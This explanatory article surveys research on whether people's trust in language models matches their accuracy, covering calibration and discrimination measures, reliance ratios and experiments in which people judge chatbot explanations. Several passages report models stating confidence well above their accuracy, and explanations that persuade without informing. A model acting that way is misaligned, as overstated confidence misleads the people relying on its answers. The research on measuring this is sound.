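# Does users' trust in language models match how accurate the models are?

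## What does it mean for trust to match accuracy, and how is it measured?

Language models are AI systems that produce text, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about deadlines, symptoms, court cases and computer code, and often act on the answers. A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct on a stated set of questions. Trust here means a person's belief about how likely an answer is to be correct. Trust matches accuracy when that belief rises and falls with the chance that the answer is right. The idea predates chatbots and comes from research on automated systems in industry, where the design problem was to help operators decide when to rely on their tools, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

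Suppose that someone wants to apply for a grant and asks a chatbot when applications close. The chatbot says Friday, according to the agency's official notice, but doesn't link to the notice, which the person has never seen. Biswas and Lin (2026) use a deadline like this as the running example in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, their study of 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations recorded up to October 2025. Among the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a real response, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% had a written-out web address in the saved text. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers. The rest of the time they carried on, but the logs don't show whether they believed the answer, had little at stake, or had checked it elsewhere.

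### Belief and behaviour

If a language model tells a grant applicant that the deadline is Friday, the applicant's belief in that answer is trust, and what the applicant does about it, such as submitting on Thursday night or ringing the agency, is reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, following earlier work on automation that treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. Either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation. Reliance also depends on the stakes. Someone who is 80% sure that the deadline is Friday might act on that belief if the grant is small but check it if a year's salary depends on it.

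When researchers measure both trust and reliance, they find that the two are only loosely correlated. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who expressed more willingness to rely on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so willingness explained less than a fifth of the variation in following advice. Many studies still use one measurement for both. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, researchers have treated the number of times users go along with a system's predictions as a sign of both well-matched trust and appropriate reliance. Errors in trust and errors in reliance have different names. Overtrust is believing that a model is more accurate than it is, and undertrust is believing that it is less accurate. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and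 underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

The belief can also be about a system, such as "this chatbot gets nine in ten deadline questions right", or about one answer, such as "this deadline is right". Schemmer and colleagues also mention trust in AI in general, which is broader than either. For single answers, treating trust as a belief about correctness seems to fit how people use the word. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in Britain judge an image classifier's predictions about skin lesions, and asked separately how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.87, which makes trust and perceived accuracy harder to study as separate ideas but makes it easier to compare trust with actual accuracy.

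### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. Of all the answers in which a person states 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stress that this is a property of groups of answers. If someone is 80% confident that a grant closes on Friday, neither outcome can show that 80% was the wrong number, because that takes a long run of answers.

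Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence ratings.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers collect confidence ratings for many answers, sort them into bins of similar confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers there that were right:

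$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the total number of answers and $M$ is the number of bins, often ten of equal width. $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it. $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in them. The bars around the difference remove any minus sign, so confidence that is too low counts as error just as much as confidence that is too high. The fraction $|B_m|/N$ weights each bin by its share of the answers. The sign $\sum$ adds up the bins, and the total is zero when calibration is perfect.

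For discrimination the standard measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The name comes from a graph that few readers need. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet: draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. AUC is how often the bet wins. As a formula:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{+}\,N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}}w(c_i,d_j)$$

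There are $N_{+}$ correct answers and $N_{-}$ wrong ones. The confidence in correct answer number $i$ is $c_i$, and the confidence in wrong answer number $j$ is $d_j$. The term $w(c_i,d_j)$ is 1 if $c_i$ is higher than $d_j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 if $c_i$ is lower. The two sums add up $w$ for every pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and dividing by the number of pairs, $N_{+}N_{-}$, gives the average. A score of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

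*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares users' confidence with the probability that the model itself assigns to its answer. It prints the formula without the half point for ties. Taken literally, that version would give a score of 0 to a user who rated every answer the same, when the score should be 0.5.

### Ten answers

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right, and User A rates every answer 60% likely to be right. All ten ratings fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is 0. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Both answers in each pair have the same rating, and each tie counts as half, so AUC is 12/24, or 0.5.

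User B gives the six right answers 90% and the four wrong ones 80%. In all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher percentage, so AUC is 1. For ECE, the answers fall into two bins. All the answers in the 90% bin are right, so the gap is 0.1, which contributes 0.06 after weighting by 0.6. All those in the 80% bin are wrong, so the gap is 0.8, which contributes 0.32 after weighting by 0.4. ECE is the sum, 0.38, which is very poor.

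It helps to add a perverse User C, who gives the right answers 40% and the wrong ones 90%.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 86% | 60% |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| AUC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The chatbot's accuracy is 60%, and User A and User C both have an average confidence of 60%. Their trust therefore seems to match its accuracy perfectly, even though User A cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and User C has them exactly backwards. An all-knowing user who gave 100% to the right answers and 0% to the wrong ones would also average 60%. A study's finding that users' mean estimate was close to the model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how well they discriminate between right and wrong answers. ECE is stricter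 than the average and detects User C's problem, but not User A's. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same degenerate case in tests of models' own confidence, which can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

The difference matters a lot to someone deciding which answers to act on. User A knows how accurate the system is overall but can't tell which answers are correct, and so has to act on all ten or none. User B could act on only the six correct answers by setting a confidence threshold of 85%. But User B doesn't know where to set the threshold, and one of 75% would include all four errors as well.

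The two users need different help. As Sarfati and colleagues point out, AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so rescaling them without changing that order leaves AUC unchanged. If User B learned to read "90%" as 100% and "80%" as 0%, ECE would drop to 0 and AUC would stay at 1. Relabelling can't help User A, because ten identical ratings give no way to sort the answers. Telling User A how accurate the chatbot is wouldn't help either, because User A already knows.

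Brom and Weigang warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high when each bin holds few answers, which is a problem for small studies. User B's 0.38, for example, assumes that 80% and 90% fall in separate bins. With four wide bins, both fall in the top one, where average confidence is 86% and accuracy is 60%. ECE then drops to 0.26, the same score as for someone with the same accuracy who said 86% all ten times. Pooling ratings from many people puts more answers in each bin. Steyvers and colleagues did this because 40 questions per participant left too little data for individual scores. But one person's overtrust can then cancel another's undertrust within the same bin.

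The Brier score is another option, and it needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. User A gets 0.24 and User B gets 0.26, so User B does slightly worse even though User B can pick out every error and User A can pick out none. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination into one number, and this result is a good reason to report them separately.

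### Accepting, rejecting and switching

Many experiments skip percentages and ask participants whether an answer is correct or what they would choose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define a measure for such judgments, the false trust rate:

$$\text{false trust rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that the user judges correct}}{\text{all answers that the user judges correct}}$$

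If six of a chatbot's ten answers are right, a user who accepts all ten has a false trust rate of 4/10, or 40%. A user who accepts only the six right answers has a rate of zero, but so does one who accepts only one right answer and rejects the rest. Palod and colleagues give the extreme case of a user who judges every answer wrong and so never trusts falsely (strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero). They therefore also report the share of correct answers that users accept.

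Neither figure takes account of what the user would have said without help. If the applicant already thought that the grant closed on Friday, agreeing with the chatbot is no evidence of relying on it. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking twice. Participants give their own answer, see the advice, and then answer again. Cases where the first answer and the advice coincide drop out, and two ratios describe what is left:

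$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice}}{\text{all cases of a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct first answers kept in the face of wrong advice}}{\text{all cases of a correct first answer and wrong advice}}$$

For example, suppose a person answers ten yes-or-no questions, then sees advice that is right on six of them and can change each answer. Of those six, the person first got four wrong and switches to the right answer on three, so relative AI reliance is 3/4. Of the four questions with wrong advice, the person first got two right and keeps the right answer on one, so relative self-reliance is 1/2. Both measures leave out the other four questions, where the person's first answer matched the advice.

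*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the user switches to the adviser's answer. Here it is four out of six. It would also be four out of six if the person had accepted only two of the four good corrections and both bad ones. So the switch fraction measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice, which the pair of ratios measures.

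Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 199 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a text classifier, a simpler kind of AI than a language model. Relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. People mostly kept their own correct answers but rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them, a pattern that an overall accuracy score would not have shown. When the words that had influenced the classifier's advice were highlighted, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and relative self-reliance barely changed.

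One objection to grading every choice by how it turned out is that this can penalize people for following the best available policy. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and makes errors nobody could spot, while a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person does best by always following the advice, yet each of the adviser's errors counts as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept that undetectable errors make a perfect score impossible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. When people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. But when each case is graded separately, their main failing is often that they accepted wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too much.

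Under their alternative, a person overrelies if, when the advice differs from their own answer, they follow it more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would. Any further loss from following it on the wrong occasions is called discrimination loss, which corresponds closely to User A's problem. The argument is persuasive, but the method requires a model of the whole decision, including payoffs, and simpler counts remain the norm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 used a plain overreliance count and 10 used Schemmer's relative AI reliance.

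### How the design of a study shapes its result

Some studies try to keep participants from checking the answers. Palod and colleagues wanted people who could follow an explanation but not verify the answer, so they gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Anyone who could solve the problems wouldn't need the explanations, and including such people would mean measuring their subject knowledge along with their trust. For their short-answer questions, Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look anything up. These results apply to people who have only the chatbot's text to go on. They probably understate how well people do when they have time and a search engine, although chat logs suggest that users often don't visibly check an answer.

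Researchers very often fix the model's accuracy themselves, frequently at 50%. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because with a nearly perfect model there would be hardly any errors to catch and every kind of explanation would seem to work. Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions across the model's levels of confidence, which brought accuracy down to between 50% and 63%. Other researchers design the adviser's behavior themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied how helpful the assistant was and tested whether reliance changed with it. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI.

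Fixing a model's accuracy in a study makes errors visible, but it can also make people look worse calibrated than they are outside the laboratory. The hotel-review classifier was right 86% of the time on its full test, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that it was right on half of them. A participant who estimated its accuracy at 86% would have been correct about the full test but 36 points too high for the reviews they saw.

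The false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is just as sensitive to the model's accuracy. Suppose a user accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are right, the user accepts 35 right and 25 wrong, a false trust rate of 42%. If 90 are right, a user with the same habits accepts 63 right and 5 wrong, and the rate falls to 7%. AUC is less sensitive to accuracy because it compares right answers with wrong ones whatever their proportions, but it will still shift if the researchers have chosen unusually deceptive errors. The balance between overreliance and underreliance also changes with accuracy, so a rate from one study does not apply to a model that errs more or less often.

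Researchers can compute ECE and AUC from percentage ratings. For the reliance ratios, they need participants' choices, including a first answer given before the advice arrives. Of the 22 reviewed experiments, 20 used this procedure at least in part. It may itself change behaviour, because Ventura and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that making people commit to their own judgment first reduces overreliance. Few people write down their own guess before they ask a chatbot, so everyday overreliance could be higher than these experiments find.

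Other studies record attitudes, with questionnaire items such as whether "the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale.

### Why "do you trust AI?" cannot show miscalibration

Trust is miscalibrated when it does not match accuracy, and a survey question about attitudes measures only trust. If 60% of a population say they trust AI, that could be far too many or too few, depending on which systems they have in mind, what they ask them and how often the answers are right. Trust ratings also cannot be compared directly with accuracy, because someone who rates their trust at five out of seven is not claiming that 71% of answers are correct.

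The questionnaires also seem poor at detecting differences in quality. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five sets of cases, which differed in the quality of the classifier's verdicts. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2% of the variation in a general trust questionnaire filled in afterwards. In the hotel-review experiment, the highlighted words changed how often people took good advice, but average trust was nearly the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7). Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude from their review that people can report high trust in a system that tends to agree with them, and that this trust does not indicate that they rely on it appropriately.

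Surveys can still track whether attitudes are becoming more or less favorable, and compare one group with another. To measure calibration, a survey would have to name the system and the kind of question, ask what percentage of answers is right, and compare the replies with accuracy measured on the same kind of question. A respondent who got that percentage exactly right would have shown as much as User A.

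## How far do people's estimates differ from the model's own confidence?

When a language model answers a question, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. These probabilities give some indication of whether the answer is right, but chatbot users normally see only the finished text. Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) measured how well the probabilities track correctness and how well people judge the same answers from the text alone. They call the difference in calibration the calibration gap and the difference in discrimination the discrimination gap. The models they tested are now old: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 from 2023, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that the article mostly calls GPT-4o.

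### From token probabilities to a confidence score

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the multiple-choice half of the study, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, each with four options labelled A to D. They read off the probability of each letter as the next token and rescaled the four numbers to add up to one. The most probable letter counted as the model's answer, and its rescaled probability was the model confidence:

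$$c=\frac{\max(p_A,\,p_B,\,p_C,\,p_D)}{p_A+p_B+p_C+p_D}$$

Here $p_A$ is the raw probability of the token "A", and likewise for the other letters. Suppose the four letters get probabilities of 0.42, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07, and the remaining 0.30 goes to other tokens. The model's answer is A, the most probable letter. The letters' probabilities add up to 0.70, so its confidence is 0.42/0.70, or 60%.

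Open questions needed a different method, because the same answer can have many wordings, each with its own probability. GPT-4o mini first answered trivia questions with short answers, typically two words long. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They calculated model confidence as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

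The researchers then told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. Participants could rely only on the question, the explanation and their own knowledge.

### What people made of the explanations

The 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Of the participants, 122 read the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read versions in which the researchers had varied the length and the amount of doubt expressed. The table scores both groups on the measures from the previous section, AUC for discrimination (0.5 is guessing) and ECE for calibration error (0 is perfect).

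| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Short answer |
| AUC, model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people reading default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE, model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people reading default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
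| ECE, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

When one answer was right and another was wrong, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four. People who read the default explanations were more confident in the right one about three times in five. This gap was similar for all three models.

The calibration gap was less uniform. On multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was at least roughly double the model's, mainly because they gave high ratings to answers that were often wrong. On short-answer questions, the difference was small (0.165 against 0.141), and GPT-4o mini's confidence tended to be too low. The general claim that people overestimate language models is therefore based mostly on the multiple-choice results.

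People who thought they knew a topic were no better at judging the model's answers. Participants estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each subject, and were divided into those who expected to get more than 50% right and the rest. For GPT-3.5, the more confident group had an AUC of 0.600 and the rest 0.579, a difference too small to count as evidence, and their calibration error was almost the same. This comparison relies on self-rated knowledge, though, and few participants knew much about the topics. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

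### Length and expressions of doubt

The altered explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with the shortest. But the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, with moderate statistical evidence that the two did not differ. Steyvers and colleagues take this to mean that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

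Expressed doubt had a strong effect too. Participants gave the lowest ratings to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ratings to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those that began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated what would happen if the phrases followed the model's confidence, with "not sure" on low-confidence answers and "sure" on high-confidence ones. Participants had seen all three levels of doubt about equally often, whatever the model's confidence was, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit. Both gaps narrowed, as the rows for matched wording show. UC Irvine (2025), in its announcement of the study, describes the wording in this experiment as linked to the model's internal confidence, which makes the simulation sound like a live test.

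The researchers also chose the cut-off points between the three phrases to give the best scores on those same ratings, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the best cut-offs were 65% and 75%, which gave the AUC of 0.694. Averaged over every setting they tried, the AUC was 0.649, still better than the 0.589 for default explanations. Another 81 participants read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the improvement was about as large. The benefit seems real, but it may be smaller than the difference in the headline scores.

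To produce the doubt, the researchers told the model to write why it was not sure, and this sometimes spoiled the content as well as the tone. In one published example, about two carts that collide and stick together, A is correct, but the short "not sure" version goes on to give D as the correct answer. A reader who marked that explanation down may have been reacting to the contradiction.

Wording that matched the model's confidence did not improve participants' own answers. They recognised doubtful answers more often but had no better answer to give. In ordinary use people can look up an answer they doubt, so the experiment probably understates the value of a warning.

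### Was the set of questions unusually hard?

Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions evenly over the range of model confidence, so the models were wrong more often than they would be on a normal mix of questions. A participant who reasonably expected chatbots to be reliable, based on daily use, could therefore have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

The study's appendix shows how much the choice of questions matters. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of all the MMLU questions and 55% of those in the experiment. For PaLM 2 the figures were 51% and 50%. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions and 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who rated every answer at the model's accuracy on the larger set would have a calibration error of 0.08 for GPT-3.5, 0.01 for PaLM 2 and 0.22 for GPT-4o mini. The real participants' errors were 0.264, 0.291 and 0.165.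 The choice of questions could therefore explain the whole overestimate for GPT-4o mini, where real participants did better than this hypothetical one, but it explains almost none of the overestimate for PaLM 2.

That doesn't quite settle the matter for the older models, because people don't form their expectations on MMLU. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes and capital cities may have seen it get nine answers in ten right, and may expect similar accuracy on college physics. Psychologists have also known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder. An easier set of questions might have turned some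 of the overestimate into an underestimate, so the size of the calibration gap is best read as specific to the questions used.

A mistaken expectation about the chatbot's overall accuracy, however, can't explain the discrimination gap or produce an AUC of 0.59. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a participant who expects too much and adds 20 points to every rating gets the same score.

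The selected questions made discrimination harder for two of the three models, even though the selection spread out only the models' confidence scores, which could have favoured them. On the full sets, the models' AUC was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM 2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini. Tied ratings are a smaller concern, because the researchers describe their method as the Mann-Whitney approach, which normally counts a tie as half, and they give 0.5 as the score for guessing. The printed formula gives no credit for ties. If it were used, it would put people at a disadvantage, since they repeat a rating far more often than a model repeats a probability to several decimals.

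It is uncertain how well people would do on an ordinary mix of questions, where more of the errors might be obvious.

### Why the text sounds surer than the probabilities

A model with fairly informative probabilities could in principle produce explanations that reflect them. Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why the default explanations don't, but did not test either.

One possible reason for the gap is training on human preferences. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show people alternative responses, record which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more responses like those. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this training may favour persuasive text whether or not the answer is right.

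The other hypothesis concerns the order in which the text appears. A model generates its explanation after the answer, so the most probable continuation is text that justifies that answer. Steyvers and colleagues compare this to the way people come to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Their procedure may have strengthened the effect, because the prompt stated the answer and asked the model to explain it, which is close to asking for a defence.

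*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six publicly downloadable models from 2024 and 2025 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training raised accuracy on MMLU by about 4 points on average but added 13 points to calibration error, and putting the question in chat format added nearly 3 more. In the larger of the two Qwen3 models tested, both made by Alibaba, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14. This fits the first hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of human preferences from that of the rest of the training.

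They then showed each model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as something the user had written. When it appeared as the model's own, confidence was higher by an average of 16 percentage points with a true/false self-check like the one in the trivia experiment, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it picked a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The models rated all four options of each question, so most of the answers they rated were wrong. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

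That is good evidence that having "given" an answer raises a model's confidence in it, as the second hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show that explanations become more assertive for the same reason, because no explanations were involved. To test this directly, people could rate explanations from the same model before and after assistant training.

There is also evidence that models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated because it doesn't reflect their internal estimates of accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that well-calibrated information about accuracy lies along one direction in models' internal activity, while stated confidence lies along another that is almost unrelated to it. Calibration improved when the researchers adjusted the activity so that the stated confidence followed the internal estimate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues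 (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point to another cause. Most tests of language models mark answers as right or wrong, so a model may earn a point by guessing but never by admitting that it doesn't know.

### Newer models

Most recent studies ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, partly because companies often don't release token probabilities for their best models. This stated confidence is a different measure from the one in the 2025 study, and the two can differ a lot.

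On average, models' stated confidence is still too high. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One task was to guess the age at which a person died, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and to estimate the chance that the guess fell within a certain range. For a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence was 34% when the true chance was 10%, and for a margin of 20 years it was 81% when the true chance was 92%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on this task. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other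 models.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and found a wide spread in their Brier scores, where lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and Opus was underconfident on every type of question.

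A good score on one test also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on questions about charts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got 97% right, but Fable's average stated confidence was 89% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, also stated 98% but got 84% right.

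The largest overestimate is in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast for the 87 that qualified was 62%, but it settled only nine of them, or 10%. The forecasts were still somewhat useful for deciding which problems to try first, with an AUC of 0.71. The model made them before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUC in mathematics was 0.50 when it gave its confidence before solving a problem and 0.79 when it did so afterwards.

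Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUC values for discrimination on factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The three models in the 2025 study fall in the middle of that range. Yona and colleagues also calculated how many correct answers are lost when someone uses a model's confidence to discard doubtful ones. Reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% this way means discarding 52% of the correct answers if the AUC is 0.71, and about 28% if it is 0.85. So even a user who could see the model's confidence in full could not reliably tell which answers to believe.

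Newer models may be better than this, at least on easy material. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on TriviaQA, the source of the 2025 study's short-answer questions. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.94 and 0.96. However, they made only eight and nine errors in 99 questions, so one or two more mistakes made with high confidence would have changed the result noticeably. The researchers also had to correct the marks for seven answers that automatic marking had wrongly failed. A correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and such marking errors matter more when real errors are rare.

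### People reading newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the human half of the 2025 study with current models, so it is unknown whether people still score about 0.6 when they read explanations from, say, Claude Sonnet 5. If they do, and the trivia result for the models holds up, the discrimination gap has roughly doubled. The gap could instead have shrunk if newer models' explanations convey more of their uncertainty without prompting.

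*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It used recordings in which a person describes puzzle pieces and an AI system picks and places them on a board the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people these exchanges, in five versions, and asked whether the system had picked the right piece. When people saw only the system's ordinary message, their judgments had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. When the researchers separately asked a model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its answers had an AUC of 0.65. The 0.15 difference is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found, though a message saying that the system placed a pink spiral gives a reader less to judge than an explanation of a physics problem. The model's raw token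 probabilities were badly calibrated, averaging 97% when 53% of the placements were right.

Poelitz and colleagues also tried adding doubt to the messages live, rather than selecting ratings afterwards. When they used their knowledge of the correct pieces to hedge the wrong placements, and included a precise description of the piece, people accepted only 36% of those placements. They then used the model's own uncertainty to choose which messages to hedge. That signal had an AUC of about 0.55 for detecting errors, and people deferred to it without making better decisions. Matching the wording to model confidence helped in the 2025 study because confidence there predicted correctness fairly well, with an AUC of around 0.75.

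## Can people tell right answers from wrong ones they cannot check?

People who read a chatbot's explanation and look nothing up are only a little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, their AUC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Those participants read short justifications of the answer. Other kinds of text, such as the model's working or a list of reasons to doubt the answer, might help more. Palod and colleagues compared several kinds in May 2026, using problems too hard for most participants to solve.

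### Five ways to present an answer

The researchers divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and asked each person to judge eight answers, half of them wrong, to problems from the Indian entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that R1 produced while working out the answer. A third read a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The other two groups read explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One group read arguments that the answer was right, and the other read arguments for and against it.

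| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Judgment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
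| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Judgment accuracy is the share of answers, right and wrong, that people judged correctly. Half the answers were right, so accepting all of them would have scored 50%. With that even split, the accuracy of yes-or-no judgments equals their AUC, so these groups had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.60. None of the explanations raised AUC above the level Steyvers and colleagues had found.

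Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that they increase false trust compared with the answer alone. The table supports only part of this. Acceptance rose from 57% to about 65%, but the false trust rate was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. The researchers suggest that the answer-only group scored badly because people with limited knowledge can't judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it also implies that the explanations were at least somewhat informative.

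With the traces, acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. If the traces had only made people more willing to say yes, people would have accepted more wrong answers too. One-sided arguments fit the researchers' description better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points. Palod and colleagues also say that only arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summaries did too, by smaller margins.

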